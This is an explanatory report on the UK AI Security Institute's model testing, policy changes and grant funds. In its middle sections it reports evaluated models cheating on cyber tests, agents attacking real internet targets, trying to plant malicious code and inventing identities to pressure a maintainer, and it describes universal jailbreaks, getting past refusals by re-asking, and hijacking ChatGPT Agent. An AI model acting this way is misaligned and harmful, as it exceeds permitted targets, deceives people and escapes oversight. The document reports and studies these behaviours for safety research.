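The misconfiguration matters most for interpreting the result. Mathur stressed in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that breaking into a network is different from starting inside it, and Zero Energy mainly tested what a model can do once inside. The institute plans to test both starting positions in the next version. The fault does not explain why the two Astra models always succeeded and Sol never did, unless Sol missed an opening that the others found.

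Some of the test's other limits make the result look too low. The institute thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human helper could improve on it. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. That comparison seems more useful to most organisations than one with a hardened target, because they have old equipment and few people watching for intruders.

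The reported Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, so they do not yet show how Anthropic's or Google's models perform on a defended network.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

An attacker who cannot get past a company's safeguards can use an open-weight model, because its developer cannot monitor users or withdraw the model after release. In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of how far such models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability. The institute found an older closed model that scored about the same as the open one and counted the months between their release dates. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already cited outside data that put the gap in general AI abilities at four to eight months.

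The researchers gave models five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. The institute therefore estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025.

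The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full attempt at a range, with 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek's model refused a few tasks, but the testers got round the refusals by asking again.

The estimate is less precise than it looks. Only 8 of the 70 tasks were at expert level, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than a Claude model seven months older that was not among the best of its time. The institute treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it could not sustain work on long tasks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, which could make the gap look slightly too large.

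The institute also warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Haigh's December forecast depended on such a prediction. He took a lag of four to six months from the institute's reporting and concluded that open-weight models with abilities like Astra's would probably appear during 2027. Soon after the July study, the institute and its US counterpart reported that the open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. The US counterpart also tests Chinese models on its own.

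### When the models went beyond the test

A test of hacking ability can fail because the model cheats. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Mythos Preview tried to cheat 7.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%, according to figures from the institute's study cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. He added that every company's models did this to some degree, OpenAI's more than Anthropic's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 most often cheated by attacking a system other than the target.

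A few days later, some of the models the institute was testing attacked targets on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes an exercise in which researchers ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent (a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

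In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but conceded that human vigilance had narrowly prevented a worse result in several cases.

The two Sol actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine runs. That is 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for Sol. These rates are not a reliable measure of how the two companies' products behave. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Most of the actions also belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. OpenAI's models did worse on cheating and Anthropic's did worse here, which suggests that a ranking of companies depends heavily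 on which misconduct testers choose to count.

The institute's own choices contributed to the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The institute has not established when the agents understood that their targets were real.

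The institute's security staff noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after it began, when they saw data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. They stopped the runs within an hour. The alert came from general monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. The institute had some earlier warning that its precautions might be inadequate. In April its engineers had found that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform could identify the institute and one of the human operators.

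The institute has since begun introducing tighter network controls and live monitoring, and the Zero Energy tests ran without internet access. It also said it would work with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, on an outside review. The incident was a failure of containment by a government body whose job is to reduce AI risk, though the institute published an unflattering account within weeks. The incident also gave researchers evidence of how models behave on the open internet, which a sealed simulation could not have provided.

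### Chemistry, biology and safeguards

The best public source for chemistry and biology is still the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which covers models released up to October 2025. Unlike the institute's cyber studies, it does not name the models or their developers.

The institute tested scientific knowledge with two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions. People with a PhD or similar experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models first beat these experts in biology in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts' 38%, or about 61%. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that, or a little over 80%. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts at giving advice based on photographs of laboratory work.

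To test whether models can help people do something rather than just answer questions, the institute asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group succeeded.

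A workable protocol does not guarantee a successful experiment. The institute had some of the AI-written protocols checked in a laboratory. It says that novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, but it gave no figures, which would be the most direct evidence of danger. Models still struggled to complete one genetic design task from start to finish.

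The institute also tried to defeat the companies' safeguards. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, and found one for every system it tested. The effort varied greatly. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a known weakness that unlocked one model's answers about biological misuse. Unlocking such answers from another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new method of attack.

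The improvement is uneven. Simple, widely available attacks worked on some recent models, and defences were usually weaker outside biology. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. Among models in a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (*R*² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort a company puts into its defences. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems, so hours of expert work may become a poor measure of safety.

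Open-weight models are the hardest to protect because anyone with the weights can easily remove a trained refusal. One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models with little damage to their other abilities, but that further training might undo it.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covers abilities that might help a system escape human control. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, such as obtaining computing power, the success rate of the best models rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The institute also searched more than 2,700 transcripts for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test) and found no model that reasoned openly about doing so. This offers only limited reassurance, because a model could sandbag without writing down a plan.

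The institute gave up much of the value of comparing companies by leaving out names. Its stated aim was to show general trends, not to rank developers. But a hospital or ministry that wanted to avoid the model with the 10-minute weakness could not identify it from the publication. Withholding the name until the company had fixed the weakness would be easy to defend, because publishing it earlier would have helped attackers, but permanent anonymity mainly protects the company's reputation.

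### What secret knowledge adds

Government experts can make the tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits governments with deep expertise in cyber security, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, which is the study of who might attack and how. Testers with this background know which information is hard to obtain, and they may recognise a correct and dangerous answer that is not in any public textbook.

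It is hard to know how much difference this makes in practice. The NCSC, a security agency, is known to have helped by reviewing Zero Energy, but the institute has not explained how much classified material shaped any particular chemistry or biology test.

The institute withholds details of its high-risk tasks and its methods for them to prevent misuse. Much of this information need not be classified to be dangerous, since a list of the dangerous questions that a model answers well could guide an attacker even if every fact in it came from published science. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of future training data, where they would make a model look more capable than it is.

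Another government's institute can check tests that outside scientists cannot see. The UK and US institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, but they do not share a standard method. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to this, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Without a shared method, differences between the institutes' results are harder to interpret.

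### Duplication and free quality control

Companies already test their own models, so the government is partly paying for work on Astra's cyber abilities that would happen anyway. In August 2026, four months before the Zero Energy results, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that internal tests had left the company unable to rule out "critical" capabilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, also found a large improvement, with success on its hard challenges rising from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with Astra.

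CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reported that the institute said Zero Energy supported OpenAI's rating. Such confirmation has some value because a company may play down a danger to avoid restrictions, or exaggerate one to advertise how capable its model is.

Tests of how models behave answer the objection better. After its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted targets. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and Astra 0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But AISI reported that in its own simulations in September, Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

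Both results can be correct because the tests were different. Socket, a software security company, writes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra's better behaviour in OpenAI's tests does not establish that it will respect limits everywhere. OpenAI's figure alone would have given too favourable a picture of the model.

A related complaint is that the institute does free quality control for rich companies. Its staff do find faults that the companies have missed. The best evidence is the universal jailbreaks, which the institute found in every system it tested, including those with the most elaborate defences. Between May and August 2025, it worked with OpenAI to test and improve the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on the customer's behalf.

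The most detailed public example comes from the US institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute's testers found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent had access to and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says its collaboration with the two institutes led to rapid fixes. Anthropic says the institutes' findings helped it strengthen its defences, and NIST has cited both companies' accounts as proof of concrete improvements.

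These accounts come from organisations that all benefit from presenting their cooperation as successful, and none shows how many reported flaws a company left unfixed. Still, the cases are specific enough to show that the testers found real faults. Repairs also benefit the product's users and anyone a criminal might have attacked with its help, so the public money does not benefit only the developer.

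The demand on staff time is a better reason for concern. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute does security work both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help leading developers secure their systems. A specialist who spends a month repairing one company's filter has less time for comparisons that no company would make. Charging the companies would recover some of the cost, but an institute that depended on their fees would have a reason to keep them happy.

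## The UK's change from safety to security in 2025 and its grants on AI's effects on society

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and ruled out work on bias, which the previous government had assigned to it in 2023. The institute's tests of hacking and weapons knowledge fit easily under "security", but its studies of persuasion and emotional reliance fit less well, and the change seemed to narrow its work in a way that could have ended them. The institute's research and grants before and after that date offer some evidence of how far a minister can change research by changing a remit.

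### What the minister announced

Kyle announced the change on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference. His department said in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and the institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

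Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with removing a subject from it. Ten days later he gave Parliament a slightly different account. In a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) justified the change by saying that it would match what the public expected of the institute, for which he cited no evidence, and that AI systems had become clearly more capable in areas relevant to national security over the previous 18 months.

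Kyle also wrote in the letter that the government would now deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for biased systems, and his department's work on AI assurance, which concerns safe and responsible adoption across the economy. As he described them, neither involved testing frontier models before release. The institute was the part of government with access to unreleased models, so moving the work on bias elsewhere probably meant that no official would test those models for it.

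Kyle kept risks from the models themselves within the institute's work, though they have little to do with criminals or hostile states. He cited a warning in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that such risks might arise alongside those from people misusing models. He also wrote that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. Open models had been within its scope since 2023, but the instruction shows how directly a minister could steer the work. The institute was a directorate in Kyle's own department, and he changed its remit before telling Parliament.

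The press release also announced an agreement between Anthropic and the government's new Sovereign AI unit to explore how Anthropic's models could improve public services. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in the release to keep working with the institute on evaluations. The government was therefore seeking business from a company whose products its staff tested, although a different unit negotiated the agreement.

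### How critics and defenders read the change

The sharpest criticism concerned bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches the social effects of data and AI, said the government risked leaving unaddressed a range of harms it had promised to tackle through the AI Safety Institute. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and thought inaction could turn the public against the technology. In a fuller statement in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he accepted that national security was an essential duty of government but said someone still had to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

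Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a downgrade of ethical considerations. He worried about who decides what data goes into AI models, and argued that if the government lost interest, it would leave that decision to the largest internet platforms.

In the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Heidy Khlaaf took the new defence links as a worrying sign that the government was turning to the military use of frontier AI. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. She warned that superficial checks could lead to such systems being declared safe too early, and that evaluation had to be "insulated from industry partnerships". Kyle had described the defence laboratory's role more narrowly, as helping to assess what advanced models could do in dual-use science, which has both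 peaceful and military uses. But Khlaaf's point about industry applies directly to a press release that announced both a change to the testing body and a deal with one of the companies it tests.

*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the American advocacy group the Center for AI Policy, objected to the word "security" and saw a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". Safety covers harm in general, including harm from a faulty product, while security usually implies an attacker. By that definition, a chatbot that makes a lonely user lonelier is a safety problem even though no attacker is involved.

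Some people saw a foreign policy motive. That week, the United Kingdom and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised AI safety efforts. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on an international law blog, treats the renaming as part of a British move towards American priorities. The timing supports this reading, but Kyle never gave alignment with the United States as a reason, and the US government did not rename its institute until June.

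Hogarth, the institute's chair, defended the change by saying the institute had focused on security "from the start". MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes a more conditional response from Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation: "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on."

Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, agreed with Hogarth that the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks. But she argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the new name therefore "achieves little". She would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI. She also thought the institute would stop considering disinformation, but the government had not said this and it proved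 wrong.

### Whether there was any bias research to lose

Bias was part of the institute's original remit. When UK ministers launched it in 2023, they promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* to explore all risks, starting with "social harms like bias and misinformation". The founding paper listed bias among the subjects for early tests and gave tools for finding bias in training data as an example of possible research.

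UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published a year before the renaming, describes two small studies of this kind that the institute did itself. In one, staff repeated a 2023 experiment by Bianchi and colleagues on stereotypes in AI-generated pictures, using newer models and the first 12 images from each. The pictures had improved in quality, but the stereotypes remained. When staff asked for "a poor white person", some models still produced mostly people who were not white.

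For the other study, which was new, the researchers invented profiles of teenagers with various interests and personalities, then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. They asked a language model, acting as a friend, to recommend a career. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The test was well designed for its purpose because the two careers pay differently, so the bias would cost somebody money. However, the institute had prepared the study to show policymakers what AI could do, and did not present it as robust evaluation research.

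Even then, the institute wrote that its next studies of social effects would concentrate on psychological harm and on what people come to believe. By October 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the institute's work on societal impacts as research into whether AI could manipulate beliefs and whether its advice was safe and beneficial, and did not include bias among its examples.

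Kyle therefore seems to have ruled out work on bias that the institute had already stopped doing, at least in public. Hogarth and Bhatti were roughly right about the balance of the work, and Birtwistle was right that the government had abandoned a commitment. Until February 2025, staff could have returned to bias when they had time, but afterwards they would have had to go against a minister's explicit statement. The institute has always kept part of its programme confidential, so published documents cannot show whether anyone stopped an unpublished bias project that month.

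### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

Kyle's Conservative predecessor, Michelle Donelan, had widened the institute's remit nine months before he narrowed it. At an international summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024, she offered up to £8.5 million for outside research on how society could withstand the effects of AI. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* described the grants as a way to "broaden the Institute's remit" to systemic AI safety, which concerns the institutions and infrastructure around AI models. The government's example was a project to limit fake images by changing how online platforms spread them, rather than the models that generate them.

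The institute opened the first phase of the scheme to applicants in October 2024, under Labour, after the government that announced it had left office. UK AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* explained how the grants would complement the institute's own tests. An evaluation might find that a model can help with a cyber-attack, while a systemic project would study how vulnerable a power grid is to such an attack and how to protect it. The institute wanted to understand the risks in important sectors, build a community of researchers and find remedies that later phases could promote.

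Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the first phase had £4 million of the £8.5 million, which equals 20 awards at the maximum of £200,000. This is small compared with the £66 million a year that UK AISI reports as its funding in *About*.

The institute shared control over the choice of projects. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that more than 300 groups applied and that over 150 outside reviewers reduced the list to 82. An expert panel then judged the 82 for merit and likely impact. Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the process, but the institute chose the final 20, about one in 15 of the applications.

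A university comes first in the list of organisations for 17 of the 20 projects, and no developer of frontier models appears anywhere. Four of the projects give a fair idea of the range:

- Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied AI-made disinformation during security incidents. They wanted to know how fake content could worsen unrest in a crisis and how to reduce the risk of public disorder.
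- Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London led Work for AI Safety, on the skills that people need at work to counter AI's wider risks. It appears to be the project that the institute describes as developing AI risk training for union workers.
- Shoaib Ehsan of Southampton, Jack Stilgoe of University College London and Michael Milford of Queensland University of Technology examined models that can work out where somebody took a photograph. Their project, PRIV-LOC, was to measure the threat to privacy and look for ways to prevent it.
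- Nick Hawes, a roboticist, and Ruth Chang, a philosopher, both at Oxford, worked on hard choices. Chang has argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equal. Software that gives every option a score has no way to represent such a choice, and may settle it when it ought to ask a person.

Other teams studied AI in hospitals, courts and high-hazard industries, and whether AI agents might learn to collude without anyone intending it. A company would have little commercial reason to fund union training or research on how its own products threaten privacy, whereas research on disinformation and disorder is clearly useful to a government. One award went partly to the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, a public regulator, so some of the "independent research" took place within the state.

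None of the 20 titles mentions bias or discrimination. The renaming is unlikely to be the reason, because the institute had already planned to decide by mid-January 2025 and start the grants on 5 February, nine days before Kyle's speech, according to its call for applications, UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute - Systemic Safety Grants*. But it announced the winners under its new name, so either the decisions or the publicity came late. The institute still went ahead with projects on workers, privacy and local government after the minister had put security first.

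The award list does not include project budgets or findings. The institute expected results over the following 12 months, so the list is evidence of what it wanted to fund but contains little information about what the grants achieved.

It is also unclear whether the larger rounds took place. In UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, the institute had promised to invite later bids for "more substantial proposals", and £4.5 million of the original sum remained for them. By June 2025 its grants page listed applications as closed and the 20 projects as under way, and gave no date for another round. This is weak evidence that no later round took place, since it was too early to judge the first projects. The three grant schemes the institute had run by 2026 were probably the Systemic Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project, a larger fund for research on alignment. A second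 round of the Systemic Safety Grants under the same name would not have added to that count.

### The Challenge Fund

The institute opened its next scheme, the Challenge Fund, on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the renaming. Each project could receive between £50,000 and £200,000, the same maximum as before. The subjects were closer to the institute's new name. UK AISI's *Grants* asked for research on four security challenges and emphasised cyber-attacks, the misuse of AI and attempts to get past safeguards. It also mentioned failures in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, which overlap with the systemic grants, and welcomed other ideas within the institute's remit.

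The rules gave the institute more influence over the research:

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who could lead a project | UK organisations, including businesses | Universities and non-profit organisations in any country |
| Who shaped and judged proposals | Over 150 outside reviewers and an expert panel, then the institute | Institute staff helped shortlisted applicants refine their proposals before the final assessment |
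| Length or timing | 12 months, with one deadline | A decision within four weeks of a full application |

A research sponsor from the institute's staff worked with each shortlisted team for about two weeks on its full application. Successful teams would attend regular progress meetings, and the institute would normally pay them monthly in arrears if they reported on agreed milestones. This close involvement could produce more useful research, because the institute knows which questions its testers cannot answer. It also makes a grant resemble a contract, and a team that depends on next month's payment has less freedom to follow an unexpected or unwelcome result.

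The grants page gives no total for the fund and lists no awards, as applications were still open when the institute wrote it. The institute's figure of more than £34 million for 2025 covers all its grants, so it cannot show whether money moved from studying society to studying attacks after the institute changed its name.

### What ended, continued and grew

UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* is the best evidence about the institute's own research. The trade association techUK (2025) covered it on 6 May, less than three months after Kyle's speech. Readers can compare it with the priorities the institute published in 2023 and 2024.

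| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | In the founding remit, with two small studies | Absent |
| Persuasion and emotional effects | Part of "societal impacts" | A research area called "Human Influence" |
| Effects on jobs, markets and infrastructure | Mainly outside grants | A new research area called "Societal Resilience" |
| Crime other than hacking | A minor part of work on misuse | A research area called "Criminal Misuse" |
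| Cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology | Central | Central |
| Loss of human control | "Autonomous systems" | "Autonomous Systems", with further teams for control and alignment |

Apart from bias, the clearest omission is privacy, which is not one of the new agenda's six areas of risk. The founding paper had included it, and two of the systemic grants covered it. The agenda does include jobs, one of Birtwistle's concerns. The institute planned to track how businesses and individuals use AI, through data, interviews and field observation, and to model dangers such as overreliance on AI, unstable markets and changes in employment, which it called a new activity for 2025. Birtwistle's other two examples, inequality and the environment, are not in the agenda, though the founding paper had not listed the environment either.

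The institute kept careers advice as a research topic, for example, but changed its question. In 2024 its researchers tested whether a model gave different advice to richer and poorer teenagers. In 2025 they planned to study whether AI advice on health, relationships or careers improves or harms the user's wellbeing. Unless the researchers compared richer and poorer users, such a study could find that the average user benefits but miss that poorer users receive worse advice.

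UK AISI's work on criminal misuse grew most visibly. Staff wrote a set of requests for help with crime, such as how to embezzle money without alerting auditors, and tested a range of models on them. Another model marked each answer as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or a substantial one. The institute admitted that this measured only whether a model was willing to reply to a single written message, and it planned to compare people using AI with people using ordinary internet searches. In *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, it later advertised for more staff for this work.

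The institute continued its research on society after the renaming, and some of its best-known work of this kind came out in that period, including the persuasion experiments and the companionship trial. In April 2026 it published a study on making models less sycophantic. Christopher Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist who had taken charge of research on societal impacts in early 2024, was still a research director. A job advertisement circulating in May 2026 described a Societal Impacts team that studied crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access). Because this team covered both crime and wellbeing, and the institute had filed a new method for testing models' usefulness in fraud under Societal Resilience in February 2026, the labels alone are a poor guide to how much effort went into each subject.

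It is harder to establish how much of this was Kyle's doing. The institute wrote in its agenda that it had adjusted its programme to changes in AI and to "government and international priorities", without separating the two. The criminal misuse team is the only addition that clearly came from the minister's announcement. Work on cyber-attacks would probably have grown even without the change of name, because models improved at them so quickly. The agenda does not give staff numbers or budgets for each subject, so a team could have shrunk considerably and still be listed.

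In May 2026 the institute announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and on societal resilience. Microsoft sells AI tools to many of the organisations whose dependence on AI the research on societal resilience is supposed to track. It may be able to supply usage data that the institute could not collect itself, but it also has a commercial interest in the researchers' conclusions.

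## The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the UK institute's largest grant fund. It pays up to £1 million per project, while the Systemic AI Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund paid at most £200,000. Its backers include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, so it is a good test of whether a state body can accept companies' money and still fund independent research.

### From £15 million to £27 million

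The British government launched the Alignment Project, a fund of just over £15 million, on 30 July 2025. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, researchers could receive grants and a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Private funds would also invest in companies that hoped to sell alignment technology. The founding partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy.

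On 20 February 2026, at a summit in India, British ministers announced the Alignment Project's first awards and an increase in its funding. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the fund had grown to over £27 million and that 60 projects in eight countries would receive awards. About £12 million was new, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and three private funders joined at the same time.

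### How researchers applied

Researchers anywhere in the world could apply through a university, a non-profit organisation or a company. The lead applicant needed an employment contract there, so most PhD students could not lead a project, but they could join a team. The UK AI Security Institute offered to pair independent researchers with a host organisation. Grants could cover salaries, software, travel and overheads but not lobbying, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a collection of answers to applicants.

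Some of the funders accepted companies, but a company might receive venture capital (money from an investor in return for part ownership) instead of a grant.

The first stage was short. By 10 September 2025, applicants had to submit up to 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve, 500 on their deliverables and timetable, and 200 on the budget. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria, all of which a proposal had to meet:

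- It had to fit the fund's objectives.
- The plan had to be realistic for the time and money requested.
- The idea had to go beyond small improvements to existing work.
- The research had to have clear outputs, with some thought given to the needs of industry or regulators.
- The team had to have the skills and resources to finish it.

Research sponsors from the institute's staff read these first proposals. As in the Challenge Fund, they then helped shortlisted applicants with a full application covering the method, risks and budget, this time over three to four weeks. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decision.

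| Stage | Proposals | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| First applications | over 800 | |
| Shortlisted for a full application | 101 | just under 13% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% |

The numbers come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. At most 7.5% of applicants succeeded, or about one in 13, compared with one in 15 for the Systemic AI Safety Grants. Most rejections came at the first stage, when the institute's staff judged the proposals. The independent panel saw only the 101 proposals that the staff had chosen and helped to improve.

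The institute had planned to announce the results of that stage about a week after the deadline. This could have required reading almost a million words in that week, since there were 800 forms of up to 1,200 words each. The review may have taken longer, because the institute published the awards three months after it had hoped to notify the winners. A quick first reading could favour applicants with a strong publication record, which the institute also asked to see. It told people changing careers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field.

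The £27 million averages £450,000 for each of the 60 projects, a little under half the normal maximum. This figure is rough because the announcements do not make clear whether the total includes the AWS credits. If it includes all £5 million of them, the average excluding the credits is about £367,000. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

### Why the fund recruits mathematicians and economists

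The institute divided its call for research by academic discipline so that specialists who had never worked on AI safety could go straight to questions written in familiar terms. *Fonds d’alignement demande de propositions* (2025), the call issued by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that backs the fund, lists eleven areas, including cryptography, complexity theory, economics, cognitive science, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and benchmark design.

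The UK AI Security Institute wrote in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post on a forum for effective altruists, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical".

The argument for mathematics is that experiments can only show how a model behaves in the cases somebody has tried. The Alignment Project's *Computational Complexity Theory* argues that high confidence in alignment will also need formal guarantees. Complexity theory is the study of how much computation a problem requires, and researchers in the field have long studied how a weak checker can verify the work of a much more powerful solver. A completed sudoku, for example, is far easier to check than to solve. People supervising AI systems that know more than they do may soon face a similar task.

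One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human or a weaker AI decides between them. The method is meant to help the judge recognise flaws it could not find alone, because an opponent points them out. For some versions, researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, a property such as honesty will hold in all but a small fraction *ε* of cases. If *ε* were one in 10,000 and a system made a million decisions, the proof would still allow 100 failures, and even one might be too many in a hospital or a biology laboratory. The institute therefore asked for ways to keep errors low once a system is in use, and to limit what the system can do when it fails.

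Learning theory deals with a related gap between training and use. Infinitely many functions can fit the same training examples but differ on other inputs. The functions *y* = *x* and *y* = *x*², for instance, give the same results at 0 and 1, but at 3 they give 3 and 9. Which function a model learns depends on its inductive biases, the ways its design and training method favour some functions over others. Two models could therefore behave equally well in training, one because it had learned the intended goal and the other because it had learned to behave well until it was in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* examines which training choices favour honest over deceptive behaviour, and whether developers could detect training going wrong in time to intervene.

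Economists have studied for decades how to deal with somebody who knows more than you do and wants something different. The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* cites a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll as an example. Carroll showed that when an employer does not know everything a worker is able to do, the best contract is a linear one, which pays the worker a fixed share of the output. However, his proof assumes that the worker cannot severely harm the employer. Nobody can safely assume that about a very capable AI system, so the institute asked what the best arrangement would be without that assumption.

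AI also differs from a human worker in that its developer can change its aims through training. A system that understood this might hide its aims to avoid being changed. Standard economic models of communication treat the speaker's aims as fixed, so economists would have to extend them.

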